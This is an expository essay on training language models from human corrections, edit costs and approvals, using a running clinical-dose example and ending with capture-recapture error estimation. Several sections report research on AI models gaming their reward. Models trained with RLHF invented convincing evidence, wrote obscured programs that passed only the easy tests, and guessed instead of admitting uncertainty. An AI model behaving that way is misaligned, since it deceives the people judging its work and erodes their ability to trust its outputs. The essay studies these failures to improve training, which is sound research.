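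DPO can also make the preferred text less likely. It trains the model to increase the difference between two probabilities, and both can fall as long as the draft's falls further. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained a small model to prefer "No" to "Never" as the answer to a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely. In another experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, and the share it refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

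Razin and colleagues trace the effect to pairs that are similar in the model's internal representations. This is a worry for training on edits, because a draft and its edited version are often nearly identical. Yu and colleagues, who argued for correcting only the false segments of image descriptions, wanted nearly identical pairs because they isolate the fact in question. But similarity in wording turned out to be a poor predictor of which pairs cause the effect, so a one-word correction isn't necessarily harmful. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), earlier work found that DPO tends to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct. Questions about doses also have few correct answers. If a doctor does correct 80 mg to 40 mg, training could in principle make both doses less likely and some third dose more likely.

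Developers often combine the first two methods. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that an editor's version can be reliably preferred to the draft because the editor wrote it to improve on the draft. They got their best translations by fine-tuning on the edited texts first and then training on the preferences. Misra and colleagues also tried adding the two objectives. Either way, the fine-tuning still teaches the model to write "80".

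### Treating edits as a cost

To use the amount of editing as a penalty, the developer trains a second model on past records to predict how much editing a draft will need, then trains the writing model to produce drafts with low predicted amounts. The doctor didn't change the wrong dose in the Ortega note, so the 80 mg error adds no more to the penalty than the correct 40 mg would have.

It would be natural to blame the doctor's inattention, but edit distance can misrank drafts even when readers catch everything. Suppose a model can write either of two drafts of the same note. Draft A is correct but clumsy, and the doctor always rewrites 12 words of it. Draft B reads well but contains one wrong figure. The doctor notices the figure 40% of the time and corrects it by changing one word. The expected costs are

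draft A: 12

draft B: 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

If the doctor always notices the wrong figure, the penalty for draft B rises from 0.4 to 1. That is still only a twelfth of the penalty for draft A, because edit distance measures the length of a repair, not its importance.

The penalty can also discourage a model from admitting that it doesn't know something. Suppose the recording is unclear and the draft says "dose unclear". The doctor has to replace two words, at a cost of 2. If the model guesses instead, is right half the time, and the doctor notices 40% of its wrong guesses, the expected cost is 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. Training on this penalty favours guessing. (Researchers disagree about how much training on human judgments makes models more misleading in practice.)

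Misra and colleagues did not test the full version of this method, which they found hard to implement. They did use how much users edited drafts to choose between models they had already trained by the other methods. Their algorithm tries each model on new requests, keeps a running average of how much users edit its drafts, and increasingly relies on the model with the lowest average. If one model wrote drafts like A and another wrote drafts like B, the algorithm would settle on the model that wrote drafts like B.

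### What the guarantees promise

Misra and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, these methods get close to the best possible model if they have enough data. (For fine-tuning, a gap can remain if users' edits only partly improve the drafts.) But they define the best model in terms of edit cost. If *c*(*x*, *y*) is the average amount of editing that users would do to draft *y*, the best model writes each draft with a probability proportional to

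π_ref(*y*|*x*) × exp(−*c*(*x*, *y*)/β).

The first factor keeps the model close to the one that wrote the original drafts, and a smaller β gives more weight to reducing edits.

If β = 5 and the original model was equally likely to write drafts A and B, the "best" model writes the draft with the wrong figure exp(11.6/5) ≈ 10 times as often as the correct one. Even if doctors noticed every wrong figure, this ratio would fall only to exp(11/5) ≈ 9.

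Readers who have no way to check a dose will question right and wrong doses equally often, so two notes that differ only in the dose have the same expected penalty. Their exponential factors are therefore equal, and the best model writes the two doses in the same proportion as the original model did. More edits can't change this, because they contain no information about which dose is right.

For fine-tuning and preferences, the proofs also assume that users have at least a small chance of turning any draft into the best text. Users must also be more likely to change a worse text into a better one than the reverse, in proportion to how much more likely the best model is to write the better one. If the best model wrote all the drafts, editing would therefore leave the overall mix of texts unchanged. The theory's ideal is thus the point at which users' edits no longer change that mix, and the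 texts at that point may or may not be true.

The proof for learning from edit costs doesn't need this assumption and holds even for users who never edit anything. Every draft then has an edit cost of zero, so the original model is already the best one by definition, and the guarantee is satisfied whether or not anyone read the drafts.

A supporter of the signal view could argue that repeated training can remove most errors even if each has only a modest chance of correction, but this requires every error to have a reasonable chance of being noticed. Suppose doctors correct 40% of wrong doses, never spoil a right one, and the developer repeatedly fine-tunes the model on their edited notes. The error rate falls to 60% of its original level after one round, 36% after two and less than 8% after five. Now suppose doctors catch 80% of one half of the errors and none of the other half, which is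 still 40% overall. After five rounds, about half of the original errors remain, and almost all of them are the kind that doctors never catch.

Doctors might also read less carefully as errors become rarer, as people did in Bottoms and colleagues' Moses illusion experiment. Later rounds would then remove fewer errors than this calculation suggests.

### When fewer edits are the right goal

How much a user edits makes more sense as a measure of taste than of accuracy. She decides how her summaries should look, so if she always turns them into bullet points, a model that leaves her less to change has served her better. But her preference doesn't determine the correct dose in a prescription, and if she hasn't checked the dose, leaving it unedited doesn't show that it's right.

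Gao and colleagues designed their system for preferences of this kind. A language model compares each draft with the user's edited version and writes a short description of the preference that would explain the changes, such as "concise, bullet-point formatting". For each new request, the system retrieves the descriptions from the most similar earlier requests, combines them and adds the result to the prompt instead of retraining the model. The user can read the description and correct it.

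An uncorrected error has little chance to spread through such a system. A description like "concise, bullet-point formatting" contains no dose, so the wrong dose in Ms Ortega's note shouldn't influence the next patient's note. If the user changes almost nothing, the system stores the description it used as a good one. That is a mistake if the user didn't read the draft, but it reinforces only a writing style.

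Over 200 requests, the system reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a model that learned nothing. But GPT-4 played the user in these tests, and it left a draft unchanged if the draft satisfied a given list of preferences. A summary with a false statement in the right style would therefore have counted as perfect.

In a small test by Gao and colleagues, three participants edited summaries to fit a stated preference. They left 60% of the system's summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7% when the model had been given the preference directly. The researchers had told participants to leave a summary alone if it matched the preference, so the test didn't measure whether participants noticed factual errors.

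Misra and colleagues used the same two tasks to compare training methods, again with a language model as the user. They trained some models on edits by a "strong" user, who enforced every preference on the list, and others on edits by a "weak" user, who enforced only a random selection of the preferences each time. The strong user then edited the trained models' drafts. The table gives the average number of edits per word of the draft.

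| Training method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on edited texts | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

For summaries, training on the weak user's edits with both objectives together still cut the amount of editing by more than half. But the weak user left out different preferences each time, so every preference appeared in many of the edits. A user who always enforced bullet points and never checked a number would better imitate the doctors in the Ortega example. Misra and colleagues left tests with real users to future work.

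Learning style from edits can also reduce accuracy. Dhaipule and colleagues found that ordinary DPO made almost no difference to their Hindi translations, so they designed a method that learns from the contrast between draft and correction without imitating either. They trained it on selected examples in which editors had made the language more conversational or tidied the punctuation. After this training, the share of translations that passed the style check rose by 20.9 percentage points and the share that passed all seven checks rose by 14.9, but the share that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4.

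Professional translators who checked a sample found a smaller fall in accuracy, of 3.5 points. Most of it came from minor cases where the model left words untranslated, and serious mistranslations hardly increased. For Turkish, where the researchers hadn't selected the corrections for style, accuracy rose by 1.0 point. The damage was limited and may have come from the choice of examples. But a developer who looked only at the overall score for Hindi would have seen a large improvement and missed the loss of accuracy.

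Edit distance also ranked the models badly in the Hindi results. The two methods that most improved the share of translations passing every check produced the translations furthest from the human corrections. Fine-tuning came closest to the corrections but improved that share by only 1.8 points. This happened because of style, as the corrections still contained the old system's formal vocabulary. The comparison also used corrections of another system's output, so it doesn't show how much editing the new translations would have needed.

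### Weighting the errors that matter

The obvious remedy for the two-draft problem is to penalize serious errors more than trivial ones, as translation assessors already do. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues, 2024) uses training data in which professional translators marked each faulty passage and judged its severity. A major error scores 5 points, most minor errors score 1, and a minor punctuation error scores 0.1.

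On this scale, draft A scores 1 because it has one minor error, however many words the fix takes. If the wrong figure in draft B is a major error, draft B's expected score is 0.4 × 5 = 2 when readers notice the error 40% of the time, and 5 when they always notice it. Draft A, the correct one, now wins in both cases. But the weight applies only when a reader reports the error, so if readers notice it less than 20% of the time, draft B's expected score falls below 1 and it wins again.

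Zhang and colleagues used these weights directly in training. For each marked passage, the quantity to reduce is

−*w* log(1 − *p*),

where *w* is the severity and *p* is the probability of the whole passage. Words before the first marked error count as correct, and the model learns to write them. Words after it don't count at all, unless they belong to another marked error, because they continue a text that the model shouldn't have written in the first place. The method beat both ordinary fine-tuning and DPO for English-to-German translation.

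The effect of an error that the translators overlooked depends on whether it comes before or after the one they marked. If someone marked the clumsy sentence in the Ortega note and missed the wrong dose after it, training would ignore the dose. If the dose came first, training would reinforce it. Ignoring text after a marked error protects against some missed errors, though it wasn't intended to.

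Two other methods adjust how much individual words count in a preference pair. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses edit distance to find the words that differ between the two texts and concentrates training on them. *GAW-PO* (2026) reduces the penalty on words in the rejected text where the penalty would interfere with good behaviour. Both could help a model learn more from the corrections people make, but neither can identify an error that appears unchanged in both versions.

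Weighting errors also requires someone to judge how serious each one is. Zhang and colleagues had professional annotations, but an ordinary record of edits doesn't show whether a change was a correction or a matter of taste. Yao and colleagues recognise this problem with SALT and say developers need to separate corrections from changes of taste before using edits in practice.

Jeong and colleagues used a language model to split each set of changes into single edits and label each edit by whether it changed clinical content, whether the patient's earlier notes supported it, and whether it reflected a personal preference. They reversed the unsupported edits before training. They tested this method on summaries of hospital stays, using edits that GPT-5.5 had simulated from summaries written by clinicians.

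Training on all the edits made three models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the patients' notes. One model's average accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a scale of 1 to 5. Removing the unsupported edits kept much of the gain in similarity and avoided most of the loss in faithfulness. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, they judged the original model's summary more faithful than the summary from the model trained on all the edits. In nine, they judged the summary from the model trained only on supported edits at least as faithful as the original model's.

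This filter removes edits that a model shouldn't learn from, but it can't add edits that somebody should have made, because reversing an edit only restores the draft. The wrong dose in the Ortega note would pass through. A developer could run the same kind of check on sentences that nobody edited and leave out any that the transcript contradicts. The labels would be imperfect, since the model agreed with experts on whether an edit had support in about 78% of cases for one set of summaries, and on whether an edit was a personal preference in only 52%.

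### Recording what somebody checked

A more basic repair is to stop treating every unedited word as approved. If a fraction *q* of doses are wrong and the reader catches a fraction *r* of those, the chance that an unedited dose is wrong is

*q*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *qr*),

assuming that she never changes a correct dose. With one dose in ten wrong, the chance is about 1% if she catches 90% of the errors, 6% if she catches 40%, and still 10% if she didn't read the note. SALT gives the unedited dose the same reward in all three cases.

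Software could record which of these cases applies. Yao and colleagues suggest logging users' changes as they make them, so that the training program doesn't have to reconstruct them afterwards. The same log could record whether the doctor opened the prescription or played the part of the recording where she gave the dose. Training could then reward a dose she had checked against its source and give no weight to one she hadn't. This would apply mainly to details such as doses, dates and names, since a sentence can be a good model of style whether or not anyone has verified its facts.

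The log would have to record checking as it happens. If doctors had to tick a box beside every dose before signing, some would tick every box without looking, and the training data would label the wrong dose as verified. A doctor could also open a source without comparing the dose to it, but that takes more effort than ticking a box, and anyone who doesn't remember the dose has to open a source to check it.

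Omissions are harder to handle this way, because the draft has no word for software to attach a record to. Instead, the doctor or a program would have to go through the transcript and mark each important statement as included in the note or deliberately left out.

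## What happened when models were trained on human corrections and approvals

To find out whether training on corrections makes a model more truthful, somebody has to check what the model writes against the source. Scores like SALT's don't measure this, because they use the edited note as the right answer. A few researchers have checked against the source, and the strongest result in favour of corrections comes from image descriptions.

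### Correcting descriptions with the image in view

Yu and colleagues wanted a model called Muffin to produce fewer *hallucinations*, which are statements that the source doesn't support. They collected its responses to about 1,400 prompts and asked annotators to correct the false parts while looking at the image. The corrected responses averaged 64 words, and annotators changed an average of 2.65 segments in each. Of the corrections, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions and 16.5% numbers. These are mostly deep errors, since "two people are watching television" reads equally well whether or not the image shows anyone.

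The researchers trained Muffin with a variant of DPO that gives more weight to the corrected words. The score for each text is

(1/*N*) [Σ(unchanged) log *p* + 5 Σ(corrected) log *p*],

where *p* is the probability of a token and *N* is the number of unchanged tokens plus five times the number of corrected ones. Before this, they had fine-tuned the model on VQAv2, a large set of short questions about images with human answers. Other annotators then looked for hallucinations in the model's responses to 146 test questions.

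| Responses with a hallucination about | Original Muffin | After VQAv2 only | After VQAv2 and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 74.7% | 65.1% | 55.5% |
| Objects | 33.6% | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| Positions | 16.4% | 17.1% | 7.5% |
| Numbers | 26.0% | 17.1% | 14.4% |

The 34.8% improvement in the paper's abstract is the relative fall in object hallucinations only. For hallucinations of any kind, the relative fall is 26%, and half of it came from training on VQAv2. The corrections still seem to have done something that VQAv2 couldn't, because errors about objects and positions fell only after the model had trained on the corrections. The extra weight on corrected words mattered little. With ordinary DPO, which doesn't use that weighting, the overall hallucination rate was 57.5%, a difference of about three responses.

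Yu and colleagues also replaced their corrections with 2,200 rankings of whole responses from another project. The model needed only about 200 corrections to reach a hallucination rate similar to the one it reached with those rankings. This supports the signal view's claim that a correction is more useful than a ranking, although the two data sets probably differed in other ways too. The corrections were less useful for a different model, LLaVA, whose hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms, possibly because they fixed Muffin's mistakes rather than LLaVA's.

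Nobody asked the annotators to add what a description had left out, so the model could have become more accurate partly by describing less. The evidence on this is mixed. GPT-4 scored the trained model's detailed descriptions slightly lower than Muffin's (75.3 against 79.7), but on another test it rated the trained model's answers more informative (40.0 against 33.4).

A further experiment shows that training on good text can make a model less truthful. The researchers fine-tuned their model on 1,200 detailed descriptions by GPT-4V, a stronger model that processed images at 7.6 times the resolution. Afterwards, their model mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and its hallucination rate rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. It had learned to include the kind of detail that only GPT-4V could see. Clinicians' edits create the same problem when they add a laboratory result that the model never received,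 so the model, like the corrector, needs to see the evidence.

### Corrections to summaries

The closest counterpart for text is DeFacto, a data set that Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022) describe in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*. Crowd workers who had passed a test read a news article and a model's one-sentence summary of it. Before they could edit the summary, they had to decide whether the article supported it, explain their decision, and choose a sentence from the article as evidence. These steps make it hard to approve a summary without looking at the article. The workers found errors in 71.1% of the 2,561 summaries.

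On one automated measure of how well an article supports a summary, the model's summaries averaged 1.83 and the corrected ones 2.54. The summaries that came with the articles, which researchers normally use as the right answers, scored only 1.55. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research that found claims the article didn't support in about 77% of these summaries. Models trained on them also made up more facts than models trained on another news collection. We would expect this if models learn to reproduce errors left in their training texts, though the two collections differ in other ways too.

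Even with the article in front of them, the workers agreed less on whether a summary misinterpreted it than on whether the summary added outside information. Their agreement was 0.19 on misinterpretation and 0.56 on added information, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reader can spot an added name by searching the article for it, but a misinterpretation may use only names and figures that appear there.

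Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned a model to repair faulty summaries, using about 700 of the corrections. The model raised the summaries' average score from 1.84 to 2.25, nearly 60% of the improvement from human corrections, which scored 2.55. When a person also told the model what to fix, the score rose to 2.47, so much of the model's shortfall came from failing to find the errors.

The researchers didn't retrain the model that had written the summaries, so their results show that a model can learn to correct errors in summaries, but not that it learns to write summaries with fewer errors. DeFacto also does little to address omissions. Workers mostly removed or replaced information, which made the summaries roughly an eighth shorter, and a summary counted as consistent if the article supported everything in it, no matter how much it left out.

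*SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024) trained models that summarize clinical notes. Training on edits to the summaries raised the factual accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by 1.35% with the DPO method and 2.04% with SALT. But GPT models made the edits in place of human experts, so the study is better evidence about the training methods than about human correctors.

The experiment by Jeong and colleagues gives some hope that training on corrections can reduce omissions. Between 23% and 32% of their simulated edits restored something the draft had left out. After they trained one model on the edits that patients' notes supported, its average summary grew from 109 to 220 words and covered more of what clinicians had recorded, with little or no loss of faithfulness.

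However, the simulated editor could identify what was missing because it worked from a clinician's finished summary, which a real clinician correcting a draft doesn't have.

### Answers that persuaded the judges

Many developers train models on approvals instead of corrections. The best-known evidence against this comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, then tested whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

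In the story task, the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The researchers determined its reward using a *reward model*, which predicts human judgments. They tried one reward model trained on people's judgments of such arguments and a general one trained on chatbot users' preferences. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Because they had noticed that people usually tested a program on a few simple inputs, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

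Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the story answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The judges didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Stories, specialised reward model | Stories, general reward model | Programs |
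|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted, after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Mistaken judgments of all answers, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Mistaken judgments of all answers, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points, which the paper's abstract gives as percentages. In relative terms, both increases are about 60%. The models' answers were hardly more accurate than before. With the specialised reward model, people judging the story answers did worse than chance.

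The judges put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the story answers both times, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the wrong answers had changed. The story model now invented more convincing evidence and kept to one line of argument, whereas the earlier version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Faulty programs were more tangled and lacked the slips that judges looked for first. One passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

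Here too, the judges missed errors even though they had the story beside the answer. But the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The judges had three minutes, enough to do little more than look up a quotation.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. The researchers concluded that the imperfect rewards led the models to exploit human weaknesses.

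### A reward model that never saw the story

While trying to build on this work, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) noticed that each model they trained on the story task chose the same answer, A or B, nearly every time. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they trace the problem to two features of the original code.

The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story. The model being trained saw only about the first 480 tokens of each story, and GPT-4o classified this excerpt as insufficient to determine the answer in 86 to 88% of examples. The model therefore mostly had to guess, and the reward models couldn't distinguish a guess with invented quotations from a well-supported answer.

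Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%. They had also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering, so they ran another test that kept these changes but withheld the story again. Accuracy was then barely above chance, which suggests that the story accounted for most of the improvement.

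This further test also complicates Chandna and colleagues' account. They define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls, and that no longer happened in this test, even though the story was still missing. The missing story therefore can't fully explain the fall in accuracy they saw when they first repeated the original training. But Wen and colleagues were worried about approval rising faster than correctness, and in the further test the reward rose while accuracy hardly moved. The model could still have become more persuasive without being right more often. Only human judges could settle this, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study.

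They also didn't retrain with the specialised reward model that produced the 24.1-point increase, even though that model lacked the story too. They didn't redo the programming experiment either, but they found that its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. It is unknown whether this explains much of the 18.3-point increase.

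Wen and colleagues have replied that the limits were realistic. They say that training software often cuts long texts short, and that they withheld the story from the specialised reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither limit and presents the set-up as standard practice. They are right that a developer would normally avoid training a model on questions it can't answer, but a reward model without the story reasonably imitates a judge who never reads the source. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about RLHF in general and better evidence about what a model learns from judges who don't check.

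Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in production systems that learned from users' reactions. They think feedback from paid annotators is importantly different. These claims are a problem for the signal view, according to which users should give better feedback than annotators. A user who needs a correct answer can still give a good rating to a wrong one she likes.

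### Who could see the evidence

The experiments on corrections and approvals differ in almost every detail, but their results follow a pattern.

| What the model learned from | Did the signal depend on the evidence? | Could the model see the evidence? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's corrections of image descriptions | Yes | Yes | Responses with a hallucination fell from 65.1% to 55.5% |
| GPT-4V's image descriptions | Yes | Not the fine detail | Responses with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3% |
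| All simulated edits of hospital summaries | Yes | Not all of it | Summaries became less faithful |
| Rewards for story answers, general reward model, original code | No | Rarely | Accuracy stayed near 50% |
| Rewards for story answers, with the full story | Yes | Yes | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% |
| Rewards for programs | Only two easy tests | In about two thirds of cases | Correctness barely changed |

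Training made the models more accurate when the training signal depended on the evidence and the models could see that evidence too. Access to the evidence was not enough on its own. In the programming experiment, the full set of tests was available, but the reward used only the two easiest, and the model learned to pass tests of that kind.

Six results are too few to establish a rule, and no experiment in the table varied the judge's access to the evidence separately from the model's. Chandna and colleagues restored the story to both at once. To separate the effects of the model's access and the judge's, they would have to give the full story to the model being trained but not to the reward model, and then do the reverse.

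The approval results don't apply directly to edits, because an approval judges a whole answer, while an edit shows which words were wrong and what should replace them. A model fine-tuned on edits also learns by imitating a fixed set of texts, whereas a model trained with RLHF keeps writing new answers and learns from whichever ones the judge rewards.

Suppose that 10 of 100 drafts contain an obvious error and another 10 a hidden one, and that editors correct 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the hidden ones. The edited texts still contain one obvious error and eight hidden ones, so a model that imitates them perfectly makes nine errors instead of 20. A model trained for approval could keep all 20 errors and get more approval by making the obvious ones hidden, but it would get even more by being right. That may be why accuracy improved so much once the model had the story and could find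 the correct answer.

The danger that Wen and colleagues describe is therefore smallest for a model trained to imitate edited texts and greatest for one trained to avoid edits. A model penalized for edits can search for drafts that people won't edit, much as a model trained for approval searches for answers that people accept. Cursor's use of coders' responses as rewards is also closer to training on approval than to training on corrections. DPO on a fixed set of edits involves no such search, but a developer who collects new edits after every round reintroduces some of it.

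### Does training on preferences make models more assertive?

If people report fewer errors in assertive answers, a model trained to please them might become more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found early signs of this in 2023. In their data, ratings for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2 13B, trained with RLHF on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses people rated equally good.

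The researchers call this evidence preliminary. The models also differed in data, size and developer, so something other than RLHF could explain Llama 2's tone. The correlation doesn't show the direction of influence either, because people may perceive a good answer as confident. A better test would compare the same model before and after RLHF.

In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) compared seven models before and after DPO training on preferences from people and from other models. They measured factual errors but not tone. The share of answers with noticeable factual errors rose in five of the seven, for example from 18.2% to 23.8% for Qwen2-7B. They attribute the increase to preferences that reward fluent, confident answers whether or not they are true.

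The results support this less clearly than the count of five suggests, because the other two models, which started with the most errors, improved. One of them went from an error rate of 42.4% to 30.2%. The average across all seven was 22% both before and after training. Training on ordinary preferences seems to have helped the least accurate models and made the better ones slightly worse, and these figures don't show that confidence was the reason.

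Chaduvula and colleagues then changed the training in two ways. They swapped the labels if the preferred answer contained a factual error and the rejected one didn't. They also required a larger difference in probability between an accurate answer and an inaccurate one. The average error rate fell to about 12%, though one model still did slightly worse than before any training. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers and graded the results, so the models may partly have learned to satisfy that one judge. However, the largest model's accuracy on a separate test of common misconceptions rose from 50.0% to 58.5%, which gives some reassurance.

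Swapping labels works only if one of the two answers is free of errors. When both contain errors, the method keeps the original preference, and the model may still learn to favour the more confident of two wrong answers. Minimal corrections carry less of this risk because the original and corrected versions have the same tone.

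## How to estimate the errors that correctors leave behind

Teams that correct AI drafts differ in their texts, their correctors and the sources they can consult, so one team's detection rate is a poor guide to another's. To measure its own rate, a team needs to estimate how many errors its correctors missed. The easiest way is to have two people correct the same text separately, then compare the errors each one found.

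### Two readers and their overlap

The mathematician George Pólya explained the method in a short note on proofreading in 1976. Suppose a text contains *N* errors, and two readers find each of them with probabilities *p* and *q*. They should find about *a* = *pN* and *b* = *qN* errors. If they work independently, about *m* = *pqN* errors should appear on both lists, so

*ab*/*m* = (*pN* × *qN*) / *pqN* = *N*.

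If the second reader found 60% of the errors on the first reader's list, she probably found about 60% of all the errors.

According to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, Deming and Chandra Sekar had published the same estimate in 1949, and demographers use it too. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many they catch again. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the two-reader version in software to a 1973 proposal by Basin that used two testers. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) proves that the estimate gets proportionally closer to the truth as the number of errors grows, provided the readers work independently and each reader is as likely to find one error as another.

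That last condition fails if deep errors are harder to find. Suppose a text contains 100 surface errors and 100 deep ones, and each reader has an 80% chance of finding any given surface error but only a 20% chance of finding any given deep one.

| | Surface errors | Deep errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the text | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by each reader | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Found by both | 64 | 4 | 68 |
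| Estimated total (*ab*/*m*) | 100 | 100 | 147 |
| Found by neither | 4 | 64 | 68 |

The readers have found 132 different errors between them. If they don't separate visible errors from deep ones, they will estimate a total of 147 and conclude that they have missed about 15. They have actually missed 68, of which 64 are deep.

The estimate is too low because both readers find the same easy errors, and the formula takes a large overlap to mean that few errors remain. If the average detection rate is *p̄* and its variance from one error to another is *v*, two equally good readers will have about *N*(*p̄*² + *v*) errors in common. Their estimate is then

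*N* × *p̄*² / (*p̄*² + *v*),

which is below *N* unless every error is equally easy to find. In the example, *p̄* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.09, so the estimate is 74% of the true total.

In *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, Tierney (1983) warned of the same problem in estimating how many errors will survive repeated readings. Most people spot "adn" easily, but a wrong reference to a numbered equation is much harder to notice. Tierney suggested grouping errors into kinds with similar detection rates and keeping a separate count for each. In the table, this gives the right answer for both kinds of error.

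But separate estimates need many errors. The deep estimate in the table is based on only four shared errors. If the readers had shared only two, the estimate would double to 200, and if they had shared none, the formula would divide by zero. Chapman's correction, (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, always gives an answer, but the answer may be inaccurate. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) tested both formulas on simulated inspections of documents with 30 defects. In one set of simulations, each inspector had a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one.

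| Hard defects, out of 30 | Typical error of Chapman's estimate | Runs in which *ab*/*m* gave no answer, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | 27% too low | 0 |
| 20 | 53% too low | 2 |
| 30 | 73% too low | 808 |

In the last row all the defects are equally hard to find, so a mixture of easy and hard defects can't be the problem. The inspectors found only two or three defects each, too few for a reliable estimate from the overlap. A team therefore has to pool deep errors from many drafts. At a detection rate of 20%, the standard error of the estimate is roughly 40% of the total with 100 deep errors, and 10% with 1,600.

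More readers would improve the estimate. Briand and colleagues tested estimation methods on requirements documents, two of them from NASA. Experimenters had put back defects that the documents had once contained, and professionals then looked for them. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the methods was accurate enough, and most estimates were too low.

El-Emam and Laitenberger point out that a team may only want to know whether to reread a text, and a rough estimate can be good enough for that. But it can also lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a team rereads any text in which it has found less than 70% of the errors. The two readers in the first example have found 66%, but the combined estimate is 90%, so they would not reread the text.

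Two other problems push the estimate up. If each reader's list includes ten false alarms, none of them shared, the estimate in the first example rises from 147 to 178. Someone therefore has to confirm each entry before counting it. The estimate is also too high if the readers specialise in different kinds of error, because they then have few errors in common. This is likely when one reader is a person and the other an AI system. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human and AI reviewers of scientific papers mostly flagged different paragraphs. That could mean the papers had many more problems than the reviewers flagged, or only that the people and the AI systems were looking for different things.

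### Errors that neither reader can see

Suppose the text in the first example also contains 50 wrong doses like the one in the Ortega note, and that neither reader has the prescriptions or notices any of these errors. Both lists stay the same, so the readers would still estimate 100 deep errors, even with 5,000 wrong doses.

Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016) show in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* that estimates of a total become unreliable when many items have almost no chance of detection. No formula can fix this, so they recommend estimating only the "observable" population, meaning the items whose chance of detection exceeds some threshold. For a corrected text, that would be the number of errors that readers like the correctors could reasonably have found.

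Collecting more lists doesn't remove the difficulty either. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) show that every such estimate depends on an assumption about the unseen cases that the data can't test. Two models can fit the lists equally well and give very different totals. They use civilian deaths in the Kosovo war as their example, and say that researchers shouldn't publish an estimate if they can't justify its assumption.

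The estimate assumes that, within each kind of error, two correctors find errors independently. Two people who both lack the prescription don't meet this assumption, because they are certain to miss the same wrong doses. Giving the prescription to only one of them doesn't fix the estimate. She might find 40 of the 50 wrong doses, but the other would find none, and the total can't be estimated unless both find some of the same errors.

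### Planting errors that resemble the model's own

Planted errors avoid this problem because the experimenter knows they are there even if nobody finds them. Experimenters can also use them to estimate the number of natural errors, an idea that Briand and colleagues credit to Mills (1972). Suppose a team plants 40 wrong doses, and its correctors find 10 of them and 15 that the model produced. If the correctors found the same share of the model's wrong doses as of the planted ones, a quarter, then the model produced about 60, and about 45 remain.

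Planting errors to estimate how many natural ones remain works only if both kinds are equally hard to find. Suppose a text has 60 natural errors, and correctors find 20% of them but 40% of the planted ones. They find 12 natural errors, and dividing 12 by 40% gives an estimated total of 30, half the true number. Briand and colleagues cite a 1984 book in which Musa and co-authors argue that planted software defects are much easier to find than real ones.

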